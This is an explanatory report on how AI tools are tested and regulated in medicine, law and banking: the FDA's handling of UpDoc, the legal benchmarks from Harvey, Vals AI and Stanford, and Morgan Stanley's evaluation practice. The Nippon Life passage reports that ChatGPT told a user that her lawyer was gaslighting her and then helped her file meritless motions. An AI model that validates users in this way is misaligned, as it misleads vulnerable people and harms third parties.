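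A doctor using UpDoc's software sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text. The software applies the doctor's rules, and the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites reporting from 2024 that UpDoc used OpenAI's GPT-4 and several Google models, but the FDA's public documents mention only a "Conversation Service" and name no language model.

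The evidence was correspondingly narrow. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc submitted studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, along with software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as adding languages, provided the dosing logic stays fixed.

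UpDoc's announcement and the spokesperson's statement can both be true if the FDA counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function the agency reviewed. The FDA has not explained the discrepancy. Either way, the clearance does not show that a general-purpose model can safely decide on treatment, because the model in UpDoc's device does not choose the dose.

The conversation could still cause harm. If a patient reports a blood sugar reading of 115 and the software records 150, the formula would work correctly on the wrong number and might recommend too much insulin. The FDA's summary does not include the rate of such errors, which is the figure a hospital would most need to judge how much the language model adds to the risk.

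Other FDA decisions on AI tools do not amount to authorizing a health chatbot. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool marks suspected abnormalities on an image and does not hold conversations or write advice. In November Harrison.ai announced an FDA "breakthrough" designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

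The FDA also lets some companies use generative AI with patients before authorization, through TEMPO, a pilot program that collects data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice. The FDA has not yet authorized any AI device for mental health, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, though many people use general chatbots for emotional support.

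### The rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but it has no equivalent of the US exclusion for clinicians' software. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale. A product like ChatGPT for Clinicians could therefore avoid review in the United States because it shows its sources, but still need an assessment in Europe if its maker said it helps doctors choose treatments. The EU's AI Act will add duties for many such devices from August 2028.

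Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. They define a device in much the same way but put a lot of software in class I, where the maker can declare for itself that the product meets the rules. The UK regulator plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Its reasons may have included medical device law and privacy law, which gives health data special protection in these countries. The exclusion spared OpenAI some legal risk, but Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms and get medical advice.

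### Should regulators approve the model itself?

Under current US law, the FDA reviews a finished device and treats the model inside it as a component. One model can be used in hundreds of medical products, and if it tends to miss a certain kind of emergency, each device maker has to discover that separately. Only the developer knows the training data in detail, and it can change the model in ways that alter every product built on it, possibly without the device makers noticing. Reviewing the model once would avoid repeated work and would also cover general chatbots that fall outside device rules because their makers claim no medical purpose.

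A regulator can't weigh benefits against risks without knowing what a product is for. Safety also depends on the software around the model. Approval of GPT-4o would have given Stanford's hospital little information about which workflow for discharge summaries was safe to use, and might have given it false confidence. And developers now replace their leading models within months, so if each new version needed medical approval, hospitals might be stuck with older, less accurate ones.

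The FDA's paper suggests a compromise called a Foundation Model Device Master File. A developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, including where the training data came from, how the model fails in health care, how well it works for different groups of patients and how the developer will announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to how a gel capsule maker can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

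Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective. This keeps the review focused on the finished device, as the evidence suggests it should. The main weakness is that filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A device maker with a large contract might persuade a developer to file, but a small one probably couldn't. The FDA could strengthen the arrangement by clearing higher-risk devices only if the maker can show that it will learn of model updates in advance and can keep using the tested version until it has checked the new one.

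## How are models tested for legal work?

Legal AI products need no official approval, so most of the evidence about them comes from legal software companies, testing firms and universities. Lawyers are responsible for checking what the tools produce.

### The lawyer's duty to check

Most US states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points to two of these rules that bear directly on AI. Under them, lawyers must be competent and must make reasonable efforts to supervise non-lawyers who help them.

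In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA explained how its rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and where it fails, but they don't have to become experts in the technology. They must get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs. If they bill by the hour, they can charge only for the time they worked, even if the job would have taken longer without AI.

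How closely lawyers must check the output depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer compares the summaries of a smaller set with the originals and finds them accurate, the lawyer may not have to read every contract. This is in effect a small validation study, though 50 accurate summaries out of 50 would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. For court filings, the ABA expects lawyers to review the analysis and citations before submitting them.

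ABA opinions are advisory, but state bars and courts have added their own rules and guidance. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one southern state's court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

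Lawyers can't easily meet these duties without knowing how often a particular tool is wrong, and Magesh and colleagues found that no legal AI company had provided this information. A lawyer could check every statement by hand, but that would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Many people ask chatbots for legal help without a lawyer to check the answers. States ban practicing law without a license, and in March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life asked a federal court in Illinois to apply that ban to OpenAI.

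Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits dispute with Nippon in January 2024 and later asked her attorney to reopen the case, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The attorney explained that she had given up any further claims and that the court had dismissed the case for good. According to Nippon's account, as reported in Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, Dela Torre then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her attorney was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. Nippon says she fired her attorneys and tried to reopen the suit with ChatGPT's help, filing 21 motions and other documents.

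Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. OpenAI told Reuters that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

The court could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether software can practice law. National Law Review points out that the abuse-of-process claim requires only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as a product liability case. By this account, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, and Nippon says this helped lead Dela Torre to believe it could act as her lawyer. If courts accept the product liability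 argument, developers will probably need evidence of how their chatbots behave with people who have no lawyer. The main legal benchmarks don't provide this evidence because their questions are written by lawyers, who know which facts to include.

In early 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

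### What Anthropic has released for lawyers

Anthropic released its first legal plug-in in February 2026 and launched Claude for Legal in May. The May launch added 12 plug-ins for particular practice areas and connections to 20 widely used legal platforms, according to ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers*. Each plug-in bundles several skills for Claude with links to other legal software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) names OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as general-purpose rivals for the same work.

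The evidence on Anthropic's product page *Claude for legal teams* consists of customer testimonials. One customer reports that its lawyers compared redlines (marked-up changes to a contract) without knowing which model had written them, and found that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the customer's current model every time. Blind review is a good method, but the testimonial omits how many contracts the lawyers reviewed and which model Claude was compared with.

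Terms.Law's *Claude for Legal Review* discusses a score of 90.9% but warns that it came from an interested party. It also reports that use of Claude at the law firm Freshfields grew by about 500% in the first six weeks after a firm-wide launch. Heavy use suggests that lawyers find a tool convenient, but they may not notice its errors.

The law firm Allens tried the February plug-in and reported in *AI and the legal profession* (2026) that it was well executed for an early product, but thought specialist tools such as Harvey had deeper legal capabilities. None of this shows how often the plug-ins get the law wrong. LLM Stats' *Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) lists a self-reported score of only 13.3% for the underlying model, Claude Fable 5, on a test of complete legal tasks built by Harvey.

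### Harvey's benchmarks, from partial credit to finished work

Harvey, OpenAI's partner on the case-law model, released BigLaw Bench in 2024. Harvey's lawyers based the tasks on work that large firms bill to clients, such as analyzing documents for a lawsuit or drafting terms for a deal. A model earns points for content a good lawyer would include and loses points for errors such as invented facts. The score is meant to show what share of a lawyer-quality piece of work the model completed. A separate score measures whether the model supported its correct statements with accurate sources.

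As on HealthBench, an answer's good points can offset a fatal omission in its score. A memo that explains a client's contract claim perfectly but doesn't mention that the deadline for suing passed last month could score 90% and still leave the client worse off than having no memo.

After general-purpose models overtook its own system on BigLaw Bench, Harvey added harder tests. Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes one, for which Harvey worked with the data company Snorkel AI to find US case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Choosing problems this way makes the test useful for tracking progress, but it also guaranteed low early scores.

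Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whether an AI agent, given a set of files, can complete a legal task in areas such as mergers, real estate and litigation. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each grade the work against a list of criteria. A grader passes a task only if the work meets every criterion, and the final score is the average of the two graders' pass rates.

The testing company Vals AI runs the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, passing 27.1% of tasks although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. As on PhysicianBench, missing a small share of criteria can cause most tasks to fail. If a task had 35 criteria and a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, the model would pass the whole task only 27% of the time (0.963^35).

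Strict scoring suits legal work because a supervising lawyer who doesn't know which point is missing has to recheck everything. But it also makes faults in the test matter more, since a single impossible criterion makes a model fail the whole task. Harvey removed 17 such criteria for the latest version. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had hidden tracked changes in Word documents from the graders, who needed them to judge redlines.

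Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark in July. Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 14.2% of tasks at a cost of about $19 each. Its score is close to the self-reported 13.3%. Of the 28 models, 13 passed no tasks. The July and November results are not directly comparable because the test changed.

### The Vals AI reports and their lawyer baselines

Vals AI has also compared legal products with human lawyers. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks: extracting information from documents, answering questions about them, summarizing, redlining, analyzing transcripts, building chronologies and searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Law firms helped create more than 500 samples, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025).

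Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Harvey was the top product overall, but lawyers did better at redlining. Lawyers also scored 70.1% on EDGAR research, against 55.2% for the only product that attempted it. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant legal research companies, withdrew from the study and told Artificial Lawyer that the timing didn't work (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

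Vals AI published the second report, its *VLAIR* study of legal research, in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered them. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%.

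The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy of 80% matched the average of the specialist products, but those products scored six points higher on sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions about the laws of more than one jurisdiction.

These results do not show that ChatGPT is a better researcher than a lawyer. The lawyers may have lost points for brevity, like the physicians on HealthBench Professional. They also received fewer zero scores than the AI products. Every question included the jurisdiction to search, which a lawyer often has to work out from the client's story.

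Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so those that expected to do badly could avoid having their scores published. The vendors that had signed up for the research part of the first study chose not to take part in the second. The published scores may therefore be better than those of the market as a whole.

Vals AI now also tests models as research agents. In its *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an agent has up to three hours to search case law and the web and write an answer. Practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions. In one public example, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The refrigeration fails, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company stops paying rent. The agent has to recognize that in this kind of lease, the trucking company must keep paying and can't hold the finance company responsible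 for the defects.

An answer passes only if it contains every required element, about nine on average. The table compares recent results with those on Harvey's benchmark, as run by Vals AI.

| Model | Legal Research Bench, 5 November 2026 | Legal Agent Benchmark, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.8% | 27.1% |
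| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 7.1% |
| Muse Spark Open | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not listed | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not listed | 5.0% |

The top three models in the research column are effectively tied, because one of the 208 test questions is worth about half a point. The two benchmarks rank some models very differently, so a law firm can't choose a model for contract work from a research ranking. Muse Spark Open was far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at research but far ahead of it at producing finished documents. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work but trailed it by 11 points on Harvey's tasks.

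The models had the most trouble reconciling conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree. They passed 20.7% of these questions on average, compared with 28.4% of all questions. Their average pass rate ranged from 15.9% in family law to 48.8% in health law. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, while individual experts averaged 83.4%.

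### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The figures that lawyers most often quote about hallucinations in legal products come from a 2024 study by researchers at Stanford and Yale. They tested tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a model uses them to write the answer. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

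Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so they could not pick questions that made the products look bad. The set included:

- 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation;
- 70 questions about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law;
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels;
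- 30 simple factual questions, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six. The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not test Thomson Reuters' main research tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by the company's own lawyers, was not intended for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool.

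The objection was fair, and Thomson Reuters gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions and answered 42% accurately, compared with 17% and 65% for Lexis+ AI. This may be partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219, and so contained more statements that could be wrong. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. It often found relevant documents but misread them, so a better search engine alone would not have fixed the problem.

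According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. But even 90% accuracy would be far from "nearly zero" errors, and outsiders could check the Stanford questions.

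UNC Law Library was still quoting the range of 17% to 33% in June 2026, two years after the tests. The products have changed since then, so the range should not be used as a current error rate. Newer results don't replace it. Vals AI's October 2025 report found accuracy of about 80%, but for different products and questions, and Vals AI's Legal Research Bench counts any missing element as a failure. In May 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) described an internal benchmark that checks whether each cited source supports the claim. This is the right thing to measure, but the company is again testing its own products.

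### Checking an invented case and a misused one

A tool can link only to real cases and still mislead a lawyer. In 2023, a lawyer in New York filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. In the Stanford study, the Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for a rule about fraudulent loans. It stated that when a lender receives the collateral for such a loan, this counts as getting back part of the money. A lawyer could check both citations in the same way:

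| Step | *Varghese* | *Robers* |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the volume and page | They lead to a different case, from another court | They lead to the right case |
| Search for the case by name | No such decision exists | The Supreme Court decided it in 2014 |
| Read the passage | There is nothing to read | The Court held the opposite: the collateral does not count as the lost money |
| Check whether the case is still good law | Not applicable | This would not have revealed the error |

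Anyone with a legal database can detect the invented case in a minute, and software can do it automatically. Detecting the misuse of *Robers* requires someone to read and understand the opinion, so Magesh and colleagues consider this kind of error potentially more dangerous. The last step catches reliance on overturned decisions. Lexis+ AI once relied on a California decision, *Arturo D.*, and cited in support the case that had overturned it.

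### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. The entries separate fabricated authorities from misrepresented ones. Its entry for a British immigration case from November 2025, for example, lists one invented case and four real cases that a lawyer had misrepresented.

The database had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). Telling lawyers to check citations has not been enough. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

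These numbers can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases would be 0.2% of a million such filings, but more than 4% of 50,000. The cases also involve many different tools, and some come from people without a lawyer.

The count of bad filings is also incomplete, because Charlotin includes only cases in which a court issued a decision about the material. The database misses errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected in time. Some of the growth in the count may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Misrepresentations of real cases are probably the most undercounted, because an opponent who looks up the citation will find the case and may not read it closely enough to notice the error.

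## How are models tested for financial work?

Banks test AI models themselves, because neither the United States nor the United Kingdom requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before a bank can use it. They have more practice at this than hospitals or law firms, because for decades they have used statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and their supervisors have asked them how they know the models work. Language models are harder to test, partly because banks usually buy them from developers that keep the details secret.

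### How a bank checks a model

For 15 years, the standard US guide to model risk management was SR 11-7, a letter titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011 for banks and the supervisors who examine them.

A bank might have a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. The bank lists the model in an inventory that records its purpose, who is responsible for it and which decisions depend on it. Before anyone uses the model, validators examine its design and data. A model built from loans to restaurants in good years may predict defaults poorly for construction firms in a recession.

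Once borrowers have had time to repay or default, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis. If the model predicted that 20 of 1,000 business loans would default and 35 did, the bank has to find out why and may need to recalibrate the model. It also keeps monitoring the model as the economy, its customers and its products change.

At every stage, the bank needs what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which means that people with the right expertise and enough independence to be objective look for faults in the model. They also need enough standing in the bank to get those faults fixed, including the power to delay the launch if they find a serious flaw.

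### What the 2026 revision changed

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all of these steps but is less demanding. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the revision lets the timing depend on the model's purpose and how often it changes. The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

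The agencies expect the revision to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no size threshold in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the revision excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends rejecting it. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks still have to manage the risks of such tools under the general expectations that apply to everything they do. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many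 questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out many of the questions about AI themselves. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could depend on how much damage a failure would do rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

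Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that examiners may still find the principles of model risk management useful for generative AI. But banks may need to adapt their checks to models that give varying answers and that suppliers keep updating. Monitoring may have to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

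The OCC's framework is for bank examiners and does not set rules for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank can use the framework to predict an examiner's questions, but not to determine an acceptable error rate.

### Testing a model the bank cannot open

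Banks have long bought models from outside suppliers. The April guidance says a bank should validate such a model and understand how it works, even if the supplier withholds its code, data and methods. Almost every step of this is difficult for a language model.

A bank usually can't see the training data or the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers. It therefore can't tell whether the training data included enough documents like the bank's own, or whether it included the questions in a public test. Under the guidance, a bank can compare the model with others where reviewing the theory is impractical. But models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

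Outcomes analysis is also harder. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with which borrowers default, but no later event shows whether a model summarized a research report well. The bank needs experts to grade the summary, and they may disagree, as GDPval's graders often did. The developer may then replace the model, leaving the bank with test results for a system it no longer uses.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the US government that agencies interpret the guidance on models and outside suppliers inconsistently, and that this makes it harder for banks to adopt AI. The group has an interest in lighter supervision, but inconsistent interpretation does make it difficult for a bank to decide how much testing is enough.

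### How Morgan Stanley tested its assistant

A bank can test how a model handles the bank's own documents and questions, even if it can't look inside the model. Morgan Stanley did this with an OpenAI-based assistant for its financial advisers. Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI solutions team, described the work in *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025), an interview published by Scale AI. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it had a reason to present testing as the key to success.

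The bank had spent years writing answers to 10,000 common questions for its older virtual assistants, which could still answer only 10% to 20% of what employees asked. In 2022 it connected an OpenAI model to its procedures and research reports. The first answers looked good to Elliott's team. But its members weren't financial advisers, so if the assistant left out a step for opening an account, they couldn't tell whether the step mattered.

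The team therefore asked advisers and support staff to try the assistant and rate its answers. They sorted the bad answers into groups, such as inaccurate, incomplete and hallucinated, and asked the advisers whether each answer cited the right source. Many of the failures came from search problems, in which the software had given the model the wrong document, so a better language model would not have helped.

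In one early test, the assistant and a human expert each had an hour to answer about 25 questions. Only the assistant finished. Elliott said its answers were also much better, and that the result convinced managers and the bank's control teams. The test shows that the assistant was fast, but 25 questions are too few to show that it was reliable. Even if all 25 answers had been perfect, the true error rate could have been as high as 11%.

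The pilot lasted nine months, and 1,000 advisers tested the assistant before its launch, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. The team also tried to mark 1,000 answers automatically with cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after software has converted them into lists of numbers. Elliott said the team learned nothing from the results. One likely reason is that a wrong answer can closely resemble the right one. For example, "the fee is 1.5%" and "the fee is 0.15%" are nearly identical as texts, but the first fee is ten times the second.

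The team then picked 500 questions as a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it ran again whenever it changed the system. For example, if the team set the search software to rank recent documents higher, answers about the market might improve, but the assistant might stop finding an old procedure that is still in force. Tests on that procedure would then start to fail, and the team could fix the search setting before advisers noticed.

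OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that the bank tests every use of AI before deployment, and builds the test around the job:

- For summaries of research and procedures, advisers and prompt engineers graded the answers for accuracy and coherence.
- For clients who speak other languages, the bank added tests of translation.
- For Debrief, a tool that turns recorded client meetings into notes and draft follow-up messages, it built test sets for different types of meeting. It checked whether the summaries included the important action items without adding errors.

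The separate tests make sense because the jobs can go wrong in different ways. An assistant that reliably finds the form for opening an account may still mistake a client's passing remark about selling shares for an instruction to sell them.

Elliott's team also had to define accuracy, since people mean different things by it. Elliott said an internal assistant was ready for release when it gave consistently good answers about 80% of the time. That rate may be acceptable when an adviser reads each answer and can recognize a bad one. It would be too low for a tool that clients use directly, which Morgan Stanley had not yet launched.

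After the launch, the bank ran a regression suite every day. Reviewers also graded about 100 real answers a day, checking whether each was correct and complete and whether the assistant had used the best source. A sudden fall in the score might mean, for instance, that the search software had stopped filtering documents by date.

A daily sample of 100 is large enough to detect a breakdown but not a gradual decline. If 80% of all answers are good, the daily result will usually fall between 72% and 88% by chance alone. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear in the sample about once every ten days. The bank therefore also uses AI graders, which can review thousands of answers, and Elliott said they were comparable in quality to the human reviewers.

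Morgan Stanley's model risk, legal and compliance teams adopted this approach as the starting point for later AI projects. OpenAI reports that more than 98% of the bank's adviser teams use the assistant. Outsiders can learn a lot about how the bank tests it, but OpenAI's account gives no error rate.

### The 2026 finance products

In September 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* that Morgan Stanley and Evercore, an investment banking firm, helped choose the product's features. Banks can connect it to their data subscriptions from companies such as Bloomberg and FactSet, and it can produce spreadsheets and slides in a bank's own templates. OpenAI had already released tools for financial analysis and investment memos with GPT-5.4 in March, according to ThinkAdvisor's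 *OpenAI Releases New Financial-Services Tools, Rivaling Anthropic* (2026).

Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI relied on the banks' experts to distinguish usable work from what merely "looks good in a demo". Their judgment was valuable for design, as was the work of the former bankers OpenAI paid to write training tasks. But Forlini's account includes no test results from either bank, so another bank can't use the partnership to judge how often the product gets a valuation wrong.

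The product also cites its sources in detail, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* presents as a way for bankers to trace figures. The citations make it easier to check a number copied from a filing, but if the model has calculated a new number, the banker also has to check the calculation.

Anthropic has sold a version of Claude for financial analysis since July 2025. In May 2026 it added ten agent templates and a data partnership with the credit rating company Moody's, according to CallSphere's *Claude Opus 4.7 Tops Vals AI Finance Agent Benchmark at 64.37%*. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.7's 64.37% score on the Vals AI Finance Agent benchmark at a briefing in New York the same week.

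### The Finance Agent benchmark

The score came from a test of tasks done by junior financial analysts, run by Vals AI, the company behind the legal benchmarks. An early version was difficult for the models of its time. OpenAI's o3 answered 48.3% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, The Decoder reported. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%.

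Vals AI then made a harder version of the test, *Finance Agent v2*, which has 927 questions about public companies. An agent has up to two hours for each question and can search company filings and the web, open and query documents, look up share prices and use a calculator. It often has to combine information from several filings or find a detail in a footnote. In one question, the agent must decide whether the fashion company Ralph Lauren could justify buying a struggling competitor under given assumptions.

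Each answer is marked against a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted average of the checks. Dealbreakers avoid a problem with HealthBench and BigLaw Bench, where good points can offset a serious mistake. For example, if Vals AI has made a company's debt figure a dealbreaker, a valuation that gets the figure wrong scores zero, even if its explanation is clear.

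In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.92%. The top score had risen to 60.60% by the end of August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. Developers have released stronger models since then. The scores are lower than in May because the test changed.

When Vals AI gave credit only for answers that passed every check, scores fell by 11 to 13 points, and the best models got about 46%. Scores also varied greatly by type of work. In June, the best were above 70% for analyzing company earnings and answering general questions about filings, but no higher than 23% for financial modeling and comparing the prices of past takeovers. A bank should therefore expect the same product to be much better at summarizing filings than at building a takeover model.

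On one valuation task, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Nano's numbers were close, but not close enough to earn credit. Strict grading is reasonable here because a small error in an early step, such as setting the growth rate, affects every later year of a forecast.

The benchmark has weaknesses too. The three AI models that grade the answers come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models are also being tested. Using all three limits the effect of any one grader's bias. Vals AI keeps the 450 scored questions private but licenses another 450 of similar difficulty, so a developer that licenses them can practice on very similar work.

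The benchmark also doesn't test complete reports. On another benchmark, Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI scored 2.31, according to AllMind, which sells financial research software.

### A wrong ratio from correct figures

To answer one of Vals AI's published questions, a model must find the medical loss ratio of Centene, a US health insurer, and determine whether Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The medical loss ratio is the share of premiums spent on medical care. US law requires insurers to pay rebates if this share is below 80% for plans sold to individuals and small employers, or below 85% for plans sold to large employers.

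A sample answer calculated these ratios for 2025 from Centene's annual report:

| Part of the business | Medical costs | Premiums | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $84,450 million | $90,137 million | 93.7% |
| Medicare | $34,227 million | $37,210 million | 92.0% |
| Commercial | $36,902 million | $42,001 million | 87.9% |
| Other | $2,123 million | $2,208 million | 96.2% |
| Whole company | $157,702 million | $171,556 million | 91.9% |

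If a model calculated the company's ratio by averaging the four percentages above it, it would get 92.4%, which is wrong because averaging gives the small "Other" business as much weight as Medicaid, which is about 40 times larger. Dividing total costs by total premiums gives the correct ratio, 91.9%. The difference of half a percentage point represents about $850 million in medical costs.

A hurried reviewer could easily miss the error because all four percentages are correct, the citation leads to the right report, and 92.4% is a believable ratio for a health insurer. To catch it, the reviewer would have to repeat the calculation or find the company-wide figure in the report.

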